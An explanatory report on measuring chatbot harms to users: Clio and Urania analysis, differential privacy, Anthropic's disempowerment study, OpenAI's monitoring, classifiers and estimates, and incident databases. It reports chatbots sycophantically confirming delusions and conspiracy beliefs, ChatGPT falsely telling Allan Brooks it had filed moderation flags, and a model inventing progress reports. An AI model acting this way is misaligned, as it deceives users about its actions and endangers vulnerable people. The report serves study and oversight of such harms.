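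Analysts can reduce both problems by filtering first. Clio can apply a yes-or-no question to every conversation and keep only those that qualify, so the rare cases make up a much larger share of what is left. Many false positives will also pass the filter, but grouping may then help to separate them, for instance by putting novelists' monologues together.

Alternatively, a model can rate every conversation and the company can publish only the totals, which requires no groups. But very small totals are imprecise. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations, or roughly five, involved requests that broke the company's election rules. Even with a perfect classifier, chance alone would make that figure compatible with a true rate from about 0.0006% to 0.005%.

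When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio to look for abuse, it keeps small groups of conversations and skips the final privacy check, and a few authorised people can trace the results to individual accounts. The company may therefore be able to see harms that are missing from published Clio studies.

### Differential privacy and small counts

Clio's privacy depends on language models following instructions. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio with artificial medical conversations and found that an outsider could recover a user's medical history in up to 65% of cases. An earlier outside audit for Anthropic had failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker.

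Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It limits how much any one conversation can affect what the company publishes. For every possible result:

chance of the result with the conversation ≤ e^ε × chance of the result without it + δ

The same must hold if "with" and "without" are swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, including a conversation can change the chance of a result by about 10%, and at ε = 1 by a factor of about 2.7. The number δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, often close to zero.

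Software can hide individual conversations by adding a random whole number to each count before anyone sees it. The number is usually close to zero, and each step further from zero is less likely by a factor of e^ε. The size of this noise doesn't depend on the count, so it hardly affects large counts but can exceed small ones. The ranges below contain the published figure at least 95% of the time.

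| True count | Protects one conversation, ε = 1 | Protects one conversation, ε = 0.1 | Protects a user with up to 100 conversations, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 to 8 | −25 to 35 | −295 to 305 |
| 100 | 97 to 103 | 70 to 130 | −200 to 400 |
| 10,000 | 9,997 to 10,003 | 9,970 to 10,030 | 9,700 to 10,300 |

A company could publish a count of 100 cases with modest noise if it only wanted to hide whether any single conversation was in the data. Hiding whether a particular person was in the data takes far more noise, because one heavy user could account for all 100 cases. The company could add less noise by limiting each user to a few conversations, but it would then discard most of the history of people who talk to chatbots for months.

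Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) at Google built Urania, a differentially private counterpart to Clio. It adds noise when it places the centres of groups of conversations and again when it counts their members, and it skips groups whose noisy count is too low. A model then takes a sample of conversations and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and writes each group's description using only the most frequent keywords. Because of the noise, an empty group can occasionally pass the size test, and Urania then describes it with random keywords.

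Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chats. As they tightened the privacy settings, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Urania also recovered fewer of the topics found by a version without formal privacy, with the share falling from 72% to 8%. Much of the loss came from the grouping step, which found fewer useful centres. Liu and colleagues suspect that some types of conversation disappear systematically, but they could not tell which. Urania protects only single conversations, and they leave protecting a user's whole history as an open problem.

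### The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, combined filtering, rating and grouping to look for conversations in which a chatbot might undermine a user's judgement. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so the study mainly measured whether a conversation could cause one of these distortions.

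The sample consisted of 1,499,397 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which users showed malicious intent. That left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one on these scales:

| Level | Reality distortion potential | Value judgement distortion potential | Action distortion potential |
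|---|---|---|---|
| None | Chatbot is accurate and admits uncertainty | Chatbot helps the user clarify their own values | User stays in charge, or the task is technical or trivial |
| Mild | Chatbot flatters or lets a small error pass | User sometimes asks for its opinion on values | User asks for direction on minor decisions |
| Moderate | Chatbot affirms questionable beliefs or gives biased information | User regularly asks it to decide right and wrong | User regularly hands over some significant decisions |
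| Severe | Chatbot confirms delusional beliefs or fabricates information | User systematically leaves moral judgement to it | User hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

Opus also rated four "amplifying factors", conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, and treatment of it as an authority. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

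| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

Severe attachment occurred in about 1 in 1,200 conversations, severe dependence in 1 in 2,500 and severe projection of authority in 1 in 3,900. All four factors were associated with higher rates of potential distortion.

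Severe reality distortion potential is the category closest to delusion reinforcement, but it is broader. It includes fabricated information and, under the rating instructions, confident support for debunked conspiracy theories, whether or not the user has a fixed belief. Some of the group descriptions closely match the cases in the news. In one group, the chatbot answered claims of surveillance and persecution with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. In another, it treated users' claims to be prophets or divine beings as literal truth. The chatbot most often distorted reality through sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare.

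The 1 in 300 figure is for severe vulnerability, which means an acute crisis or severely impaired capacity to cope. Abuse, bereavement or financial collapse can cause this, so the figure is not a rate of suicidal users. Most conversations with moderate or severe vulnerability contained no explicit sign of self-harm risk.

The overall rates also depend on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of use, so if programmers left for another service, Claude's overall rate would rise even with no change in its replies.

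### How reliable the ratings are

To test Opus's ratings, Sharma and colleagues had one person label 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. They deliberately included many conversations that an earlier classifier had rated severe. Opus chose the same level as the human in 74% of ratings and came within one level in 96%.

Agreement within one level is a weak test of the estimated rate of severe cases. Opus rated about 1,140 conversations severe for reality distortion potential and about 6,100 moderate. If it had rated one in ten truly moderate conversations severe, those errors would make up more than half of the severe count, yet each would still be within one level of the right answer. The severe cases are also only about 1% of the 110,233 conversations Opus rated. A 1% false positive rate could produce that many, and a test on 50 conversations can't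 rule out an error rate that low.

The group descriptions make it unlikely that most of the cases are errors, but they are not fully independent evidence because Opus also wrote the individual summaries behind them. The scale for treating Claude as an authority mistakenly included some users who made Claude call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues caution that some group descriptions weren't entirely faithful to the conversations, and they warn against treating the study's rates as precise.

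The filter also missed some cases. The researchers ran the full ratings on 5,000 conversations regardless of the filter's result, and the filter would have discarded about 12% of those with any moderate or severe rating. A loss of that size would lower the published rates only slightly.

### Potential and actualised distortion

For conversations with moderate or severe potential, Opus also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. Sharma and colleagues call this actualised disempowerment. Signs of reality distortion included a user adopting a false belief and acting on it. Signs of the other two kinds included regret, such as a user writing "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted and the user had sent.

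Actualised reality distortion appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations (0.048%), and actualised action distortion in about 1 in 5,600 (0.018%). The study found no cases of actualised value judgement distortion. In one group of about 50 conversations, users who had come to believe conspiracy theories and other distorted accounts of reality reported ending relationships, sending confrontational messages and losing money, and most still held the beliefs.

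Of the five things the first section separated, reality distortion potential mainly measures poor replies. Actualised distortion adds evidence that a user's beliefs changed, and sometimes that an injury followed, but it doesn't establish that the reply caused either. Someone who thanks Claude for opening their eyes may have held the belief before the conversation began.

Sharma and colleagues think the actualised rates are probably lower bounds, because people may act on a distorted belief without returning to the conversation to say so. This reasoning doesn't account for false positives, which could inflate the rates, and they checked these classifiers on only a handful of known cases.

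### The rise after May 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers analysed more than 500,000 older conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, especially after May 2025.

The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it unfolded over several months, and an effect of the models alone should have appeared more suddenly. Anthropic also says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, which makes it less likely that worsening replies alone explain the increase.

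Conversations about riskier subjects became more common, but this can't fully explain the rise in potential distortion, because the rate also rose within those conversations. Users might also have become more willing to tell a chatbot about their troubles. Sharma and colleagues think it less likely that users' lives became more troubled.

The mix of people who give feedback may have changed too. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, 600 of them to complain about basic mistakes, and 20 of the 1,000 (2%) show potential distortion. If better models later cut the complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, 20 of 500 conversations show potential distortion, and the rate doubles to 4%. Comparing conversations on the same subject doesn't rule this out, because complaints about mistakes could fall in every subject. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

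### Users approved of the flagged conversations

In the same feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This was true of all three kinds of distortion and consistent across subjects, so it doesn't simply reflect programmers marking down bad code.

Approval was also above average when reality distortion appeared to have been actualised, which suggests these users didn't notice a problem. It was below average for actualised value judgement and action distortion, where the signs often included regret. The figure for value judgements deserves little weight, because the researchers found no confirmed case to test that classifier on.

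A thumbs up applies to a whole conversation and can't show whether the user would have preferred a more challenging reply. Still, the result fits what happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. A company that used user approval to look for delusion reinforcement would tend to search the wrong conversations.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (a program that scores replies during training) that had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to choose among the answers. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as the average answer, so training with this preference model would be unlikely to remove the behaviour.

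### Histories, outcomes and definitions

Each rating in the disempowerment study covers a single conversation. If the invented man who suspects his colleagues opened a new conversation every evening, the study might have rated 30 of them mild and missed the pattern. Many of the severe conversations lasted long enough to show a belief growing, and most of the groups with reality distortion potential escalated, but this helps only with people who stay in one conversation. Anthropic has called for user-level studies. Software could analyze a person's conversations together without showing anyone their history, much as Clio already counts the accounts in each group.

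For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a 2025 study with MIT, OpenAI ran classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to find emotional cues, such as signs of loneliness or dependence, without people reading them. It also surveyed more than 4,000 users about how they saw ChatGPT. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the strongest cues, which a rate per conversation would not have shown.

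The month-long trial of 981 people, described earlier, was the other half of that project. Participants reported their loneliness, social life and dependence on the chatbot, which transcripts don't measure. A trial of this size can detect common changes in mood but not rare injuries. If none of the 981 had developed psychosis, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% by the rule of three, or 3,000 people per million. To study rare outcomes, a company would have to follow up far more users or concentrate on those whose conversations already look worrying.

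The results also depend on definitions that Anthropic's researchers helped to choose. Their examples of value judgement distortion include replies that call a user's partner "abusive", though some of those partners may well be abusive. Opus also cannot check whether a user who reports a stalker really has one, so it could rate a correct and useful reply as reality distortion. Anthropic built both the model under study and the model that rated it, and the two may share blind spots.

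Sharma and colleagues have published their full rating instructions, so other researchers can challenge the definitions or apply them to another chatbot. But they still need Anthropic's help to apply different definitions to users' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies for Anthropic Insights.

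Each study used about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the software and reviewed every group description by hand before sharing it. The partners could ask their own questions and analysed the results independently, but they received only aggregate data, so they couldn't check a surprising result against the conversations.

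## Automatic monitoring of live conversations

Live monitoring runs classifiers while people are still talking to the chatbot and tracks whose conversation it is, so the company can change the next reply, alert someone or close the account. Usage analysis runs similar classifiers but gives the company totals afterwards, usually without linking them to accounts.

### From a message to an alert

OpenAI has described the stages of its monitoring in a series of posts. Suppose a man who has been using ChatGPT for job applications writes that his family would be better off without him.

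Software first scores the message. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the tools: classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before answering), blocklists, and hash matching, which recognises copies of known files. Blocklists and hash matching find only material that someone has already listed. The man's sentence is not on any list, so only a classifier or a reasoning model could detect it.

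A score has no effect until it crosses a threshold chosen by the company. The company could set a low threshold for a mild step, such as a more careful reply, and a high one for letting a stranger read the conversation. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its software had failed to block some content that it should have, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious the content was. OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds.

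The next step is to change what the man sees. OpenAI moves some sensitive conversations to models that it considers safer. Classifiers also check replies and block those that break OpenAI's rules, with stronger protections for minors and people who have not logged in. OpenAI trains its models to suggest a helpline, such as 988 in the US or Samaritans in the UK, when someone expresses suicidal intent, so a helpline suggestion doesn't mean that a monitoring system has flagged the message.

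In May 2026, OpenAI began to roll out a feature that can alert another person when a ChatGPT user may be at risk of self-harm. As OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains, an adult user can nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that says self-harm came up and encourages them to check in, but includes nothing else from the conversation.

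The man must have set this up beforehand. People who hide their distress from everyone close to them, as Sophie Rottenberg did, may be the least likely to set it up.

When a user threatens other people, OpenAI can take action on the account. Reviewers read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the case, refer it for closer investigation or ban the user, who can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. In its April 2026 description of the process, it still does not mention referring self-harm cases to the police.

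This system is poorly suited to delusions. Someone who believes he has discovered a new kind of mathematics may not threaten anyone, break any rules or mention self-harm. ChatGPT might answer him more carefully than it once did, but OpenAI has not described a step at which a person would review his conversation.

OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) describes software that estimates whether a user is under 18 and applies stricter protections if so. Parents who have linked their account to their child's can receive alerts about possible self-harm. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it was extending these alerts to cases where it has closed a teenager's account over violence.

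An alert to a parent works only if the family has linked the accounts, the software flags the conversation, a reviewer agrees, and the parent sees the message. If each step independently succeeded 80% of the time, only 41% of the parents who needed an alert would get one. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covers a report that found failures in these alerts. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, writes that the group, Common Sense Media, tested the chatbot extensively and found that it failed in five key areas. Outside testing can show that a safeguard fails, but it can't measure how often it fails for real families.

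Mistakes do more harm in live monitoring than in usage analysis. If a classifier wrongly flags the novelist's paranoid monologue, usage analysis counts one case too many, but a monitoring system might interrupt her work, show the conversation to a reviewer or frighten her sister.

Monitoring also changes the data available for later usage analysis. Suppose a company blocks every reply that a classifier marks as delusion reinforcement, then later uses the same classifier to count the cases that reached users. The company will find almost none, however many the classifier missed. Counting the missed cases requires a different detector or human readers.

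### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health emergency, suicidal planning or unusual attachment to the chatbot. The company had about 800 million weekly users at the time, which gives these numbers of people:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
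|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers only explicit indicators of possible planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Adding the three groups of people together would count some of them more than once, because some users show more than one sign, according to OpenAI. The number of separate people could be from 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, to almost 3 million, if they don't overlap at all.

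All of these figures count signs in users, not injuries or bad replies. The 560,000 could include someone who has lived with psychosis for years, someone ChatGPT persuaded to see a doctor, and someone whose delusion it encouraged. That number leaves out people like the invented student, whose messages contained no warning before he entered hospital. OpenAI also points out that such symptoms exist in every society, so any service this large will have users who show them. Without a comparison with similar people who don't use chatbots, the rate can't show whether ChatGPT makes psychosis more common.

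OpenAI acknowledges that small errors could change its estimates a great deal. Suppose the average user sends 28 messages a week and OpenAI counts a user as soon as the software flags one of them. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 message in 40,000 would flag about 0.07% of users each week, even if no user showed any sign of psychosis or mania. OpenAI has not said how it turns flagged messages into a count of users, and its post does not give the precision or recall of its detectors.

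Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for not describing its method in detail and for not explaining why it chose these categories and left out others, such as substance abuse. It also noted that OpenAI had not committed to regular updates. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) raised the user total to more than 900 million but gave no new rates. NPR's figure of 1.35 million people a week therefore combines a 2026 user total with a 2025 rate, and is right only if the rate stayed constant while the models and users changed.

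The estimates also suggest that human reviewers can read only a small share of these conversations. If reviewers spent five minutes on each of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning, the work would take 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 people working full time. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. Either OpenAI sends only a small fraction of these users' conversations to reviewers, or many of those it sends go unread.

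### Whether ChatGPT's replies improved

When OpenAI published the estimates, it also claimed that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had reduced poor replies by 65 to 80%. It counted a reply as poor if it did not fully comply with OpenAI's own guidelines for sensitive conversations. It also reported two sets of results from deliberately difficult conversations, one scored by software and the other by clinicians.

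| Subject | Estimated fall in poor replies in real use | Automated score on hard tests, before and after | Fall in undesired replies according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

The estimates from real use compare the updated model with the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so readers can't work out how many people still receive poor replies. A fall of 65% could mean from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

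OpenAI chose difficult test conversations that were likely to draw out bad replies, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that the error rates do not represent average use. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* nevertheless took the 91% score on these tests to mean that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time.

The improvement in the scores is also hard to interpret. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, so they mostly measure whether known faults remain. They are less suited to finding new faults, because they contain few conversations that an older model handled well but its replacement might handle badly.

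The clinicians' ratings improved less than the automated scores. For psychosis and mania, the rise in the automated score from 27% to 92% implies 89% fewer poor replies than with the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians found 39% fewer than with GPT-4o, although OpenAI had already said that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. The gap may arise because the two tests used different conversations. OpenAI also uses its guidelines both to train the models and to measure them, so a model might learn to score well with an automated grader without improving as much in a psychiatrist's judgment.

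The psychiatrists and psychologists, who reviewed more than 1,800 replies, agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, would be 0.42 to 0.54 if they judged half of the replies undesirable, but 0.09 to 0.28 if they judged only a fifth undesirable. OpenAI describes the agreement as fair. A score of 92% therefore shows close agreement with OpenAI's guidelines on a question about which experts often differ.

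Some outside evidence supports the claim that the model improved. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the MIT lab that worked with OpenAI on its earlier study found the new model significantly better in simulated mental health crises. But Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, cautions that companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

### Allan Brooks and the flags that led nowhere

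Adler could use the full record of Allan Brooks's conversations, rather than a model's performance on test prompts, to see what happened to one person and whether OpenAI's tools could have detected it.

*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brooks spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT in less than a month. ChatGPT told him that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. It urged him to warn the US National Security Agency, encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and treated signals from his future self as evidence that he could not die.

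Adler reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT sent to Brooks. In an interview with Nolan, Adler said that the company had classifiers that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

OpenAI's *emoclassifiers* (2025), the programs that looked for emotional cues in its study with MIT, became public in March 2025, about two months before Brooks asked his question about pi. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the company was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress that spring. OpenAI could score messages like those Brooks received, but nothing suggests that a high score would have changed the model, brought in a reviewer or slowed the conversation down.

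When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT claimed that his distress had automatically triggered a critical moderation flag and that it had raised another one manually. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it replied that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether automatic flags exist.

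Brooks was sceptical enough to contact OpenAI's support team as well, describing severe psychological harm and offering his full transcripts. After an exchange with an automated screening system, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and managing what it remembered. He wrote again, asking for his report to go to the trust and safety or legal team. He received a general message about chatbots making mistakes, with a suggestion to give bad responses a thumbs down. A third attempt, with files of excerpts attached, was also unsuccessful.

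OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. The company said it had since improved how the chatbot responds to distress, including by directing people to professional help and encouraging breaks during long sessions.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that safety researchers had already proposed the break reminders after the study with MIT, which OpenAI published in March 2025. Some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea was dropped for months. A timer would have flagged Brooks without software reading his messages. It would also have flagged programmers and novelists who work long days with a chatbot, but suggesting a break does little harm to someone who doesn't need one.

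Brooks's transcripts are better for testing recall than specificity, because they can show that a detector catches an extreme case but not how often it flags people who are fine. A classifier that looks for excessive validation may also flag a chatbot's praise for a wedding speech. To find out how unusual Brooks's flags were, an analyst would have to run the same tools on ordinary conversations, including some from healthy people who use chatbots all day.

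### Why single messages are not enough

Brooks's conversation began with a question about pi and progressed to talk of saving the world. Many of the steps in between, such as a compliment, a willingness to explore an idea, or a suggestion to tell an expert, could have looked harmless alone. A classifier that scores each message separately cannot detect how far the conversation has moved.

Suppose a classifier scores every reply from 0 to 1 for how strongly it affirms implausible beliefs, and flags replies above 0.8. Ordinary replies average 0.2. In one user's conversation, the replies stay around 0.5 for two weeks, so the classifier flags none of them. If the company lowered the threshold to catch them, it would also flag every ordinary reply that reached 0.5.

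Engineers who watch for slow drift in machinery use a running total instead, a method called CUSUM. Applied to the chatbot, it could work like this after every reply:

new total = old total + score − 0.3, or zero if the result is negative

Ordinary replies lower the total by 0.1 on average, so it stays near zero. Each reply that scores 0.5 raises it by 0.2, so after 30 of them it reaches 6, where the company might set the alarm. The system needs to store only one number per user.

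This works only if the individual scores rise. The neutral replies to the invented man with the diary might score 0.2 throughout, even as he becomes more certain, adds more people to the plot or stops mentioning friends. A system has to compare what he writes now with what he wrote before to detect those changes.

Long histories also make false alarms more likely. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 message in 1,000, a user who sends 5,000 messages has a 99% chance of at least one false flag. A company that acted on any single flag would eventually act against nearly all of its heaviest users.

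Earlier messages can also clear someone, as the novelist's chapter outline does.

### Reading whole histories

To judge a user's history, a company has to store it and link separate conversations, which strengthens the privacy objections to monitoring. The history will still have gaps, because users delete conversations, open second accounts and talk to other companies' chatbots. Brooks, for example, broke free with help from Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's logs alone would not have contained his conversation with Gemini.

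The length of a user's history is also a problem. If a system reread the whole history each time the user sent a message, it would process about 50 million messages in total over a history of 10,000. Summaries require less processing, but writing them involves guessing which details will matter later.

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes OpenAI's version of this approach, which uses "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of risk. ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation when a request might otherwise look harmless. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, restricts them to serious safety concerns and says they are not a general memory of the user.

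OpenAI tested this on simulated high-risk conversations. When the risk emerged over one long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When it emerged across several conversations, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. As with the October results, OpenAI gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean going from 60% safe responses to 90%, or from 20% to 30%.

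In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a mistake in a summary can affect the user's later conversations. If a summary recorded the novelist's monologue as her own belief, ChatGPT might treat her next request as suspicious, and she would not know why.

In May 2026 the summaries covered only self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI said it might later extend the method to areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but did not mention delusions. A case like Brooks's could therefore develop across many conversations without producing a summary.

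Long conversations make the chatbot itself less reliable, as well as the monitoring. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer, so ChatGPT might suggest a helpline at first but give a harmful answer many messages later. By October, it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. It chose these conversations because the models were likely to fail in them, but they concerned suicide and self-harm, so the result doesn't show how well the models avoid reinforcing a user's growing delusion.

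### Looking for harm in the user's reactions

Software can also read complete conversations after they end. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) describes how OpenAI used reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse, and then assess whether ChatGPT had contributed. The conversations came from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour.

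Some faults were visible only across several messages. In one conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer instead of doing the next step. In another, it kept promising to work in the background and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. This resembles what it told Brooks about his complaint.

More capable models judged conversations more accurately. Sheahan compared three generations of OpenAI's reasoning models on conversations that human experts had rated for severity. The newest, GPT-5, came closest to the experts' ratings and had the best balance of precision and recall. GPT-5's precision would be lower in real use, because the test set contained more bad behaviour than ordinary traffic does.

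Delusion reinforcement may escape this search because the user often enjoys it. Someone who comes to believe he can save the world is likely to sound happier as the conversation goes on, at least until the belief collapses. Users' ratings of Claude in the study by Sharma and colleagues had the same weakness. A system built to find delusion reinforcement would have to treat rising excitement as a possible warning sign, so it would also flag many conversations in which the user is merely happy.

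A live system also has to judge a conversation using only the messages sent so far. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested an early-warning system for one-sided emotional bonds with a chatbot. A language model made five evaluations of the whole dialogue so far, and the researchers compared three thresholds for how many had to raise a concern before the system flagged the dialogue. The system sometimes detected a developing bond from the user's first message.

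But the test used only 30 dialogues, all written by another language model. An invented dialogue about unhealthy attachment may make its subject obvious from the first line, while Brooks's first line was about pi. Real conversations that led to harm are scarce, so companies have had to rely partly on simulated ones. In February 2026, OpenAI said it was developing evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Without transcripts from people who were harmed, it is hard to check whether such simulations resemble real conversations.

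## Reports from users and families

Monitoring software analyzes what people type, so a company may learn of a divorce, a lost job or a hospital stay only if someone reports it.

### From a harm to a report

Users can report a problem most directly in the chatbot itself, by rating a reply or pressing a report button. Ratings are a poor way to find delusion reinforcement, because Claude users approved of conversations with potential for distortion more often than average. A written complaint to the company can also fail, as Allan Brooks's did.

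People can also complain to a government agency. Gizmodo reporters requested a year of complaints about ChatGPT from the US Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, for *This Was Trauma by Simulation*. The agency had received 93. Some described mental health problems, but others were about cancelled subscriptions or feeding advice that made a puppy sick. According to FedScoop, the agency did not say whether it was using chatbot complaints to investigate any particular service.

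The Human Line Project has collected more than twice as many reports, all about mental health. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes how it began. Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Canada, had a relative who was hospitalized involuntarily for three weeks after becoming convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. Brisson searched Reddit for similar stories and invited people to fill in a Google form. In the first week he messaged about 25 people and about ten replied, with stories that included six deaths or hospital stays. The project's support group has around 200 members, some recovering themselves and others worried about a relative or friend.

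Before filling in such a form, someone has to notice the harm, connect it with the chatbot and know where to report it. James, a man in upstate New York, believed ChatGPT was alive and spent $900 on computer equipment to free it from OpenAI. His friends knew he was excited about an AI project, but not how absorbed in it he had become. Then he read a New York Times article about Brooks and recognised his own experience within a few paragraphs. The article also mentioned the support group, so he knew where to go.

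Relatives can notice a change in someone without connecting it to a chatbot. A woman who sees that her husband has stopped sleeping may blame his job if she doesn't know about the chatbot.

Research on medicines suggests why many people do not report harms. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, reviewed 13 studies. Patients most often failed to report because they did not recognise the reaction, or did not know that they could report it or how to do so. Between 11% and 73% of patients gave such reasons, depending on the study. Others assumed that any drug on sale must be safe, found reporting too much work, or had heard nothing back after an earlier report.

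Patients can report drug reactions through official systems, which chatbot users generally lack. Even so, *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites an estimate that only 5 to 10% of drug reactions are reported. The share varies between drugs and between serious and minor reactions, so an analyst can't reliably estimate the total by multiplying the number of reports by 10 or 20.

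### Incident databases built from news

Some harms reach the public through journalists. Volunteers send news articles and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and human editors sort them into incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor that uses language models for the sorting.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and an entry in an incident database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive, the record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. A death that leads to a US lawsuit passes these filters easily, but when a man gradually stops seeing his friends, the harm is probably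 neither detectable nor recognised as an AI failure.

A small group also chooses most of what gets submitted to the AI Incident Database, where 123 named contributors supplied 84% of submissions. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that such data typically reflects how people report more than how often incidents occur.

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, only six described individuals. Three others were safety tests, and three were broad stories, including one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Software that converted the entries into numbers of harmful conversations returned 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two of the broad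 stories accounted for almost all of the 2025 figure.

The OECD monitor's matches rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and broad stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor processes news in four-day windows, so it can count a later article about the same death as a new incident.

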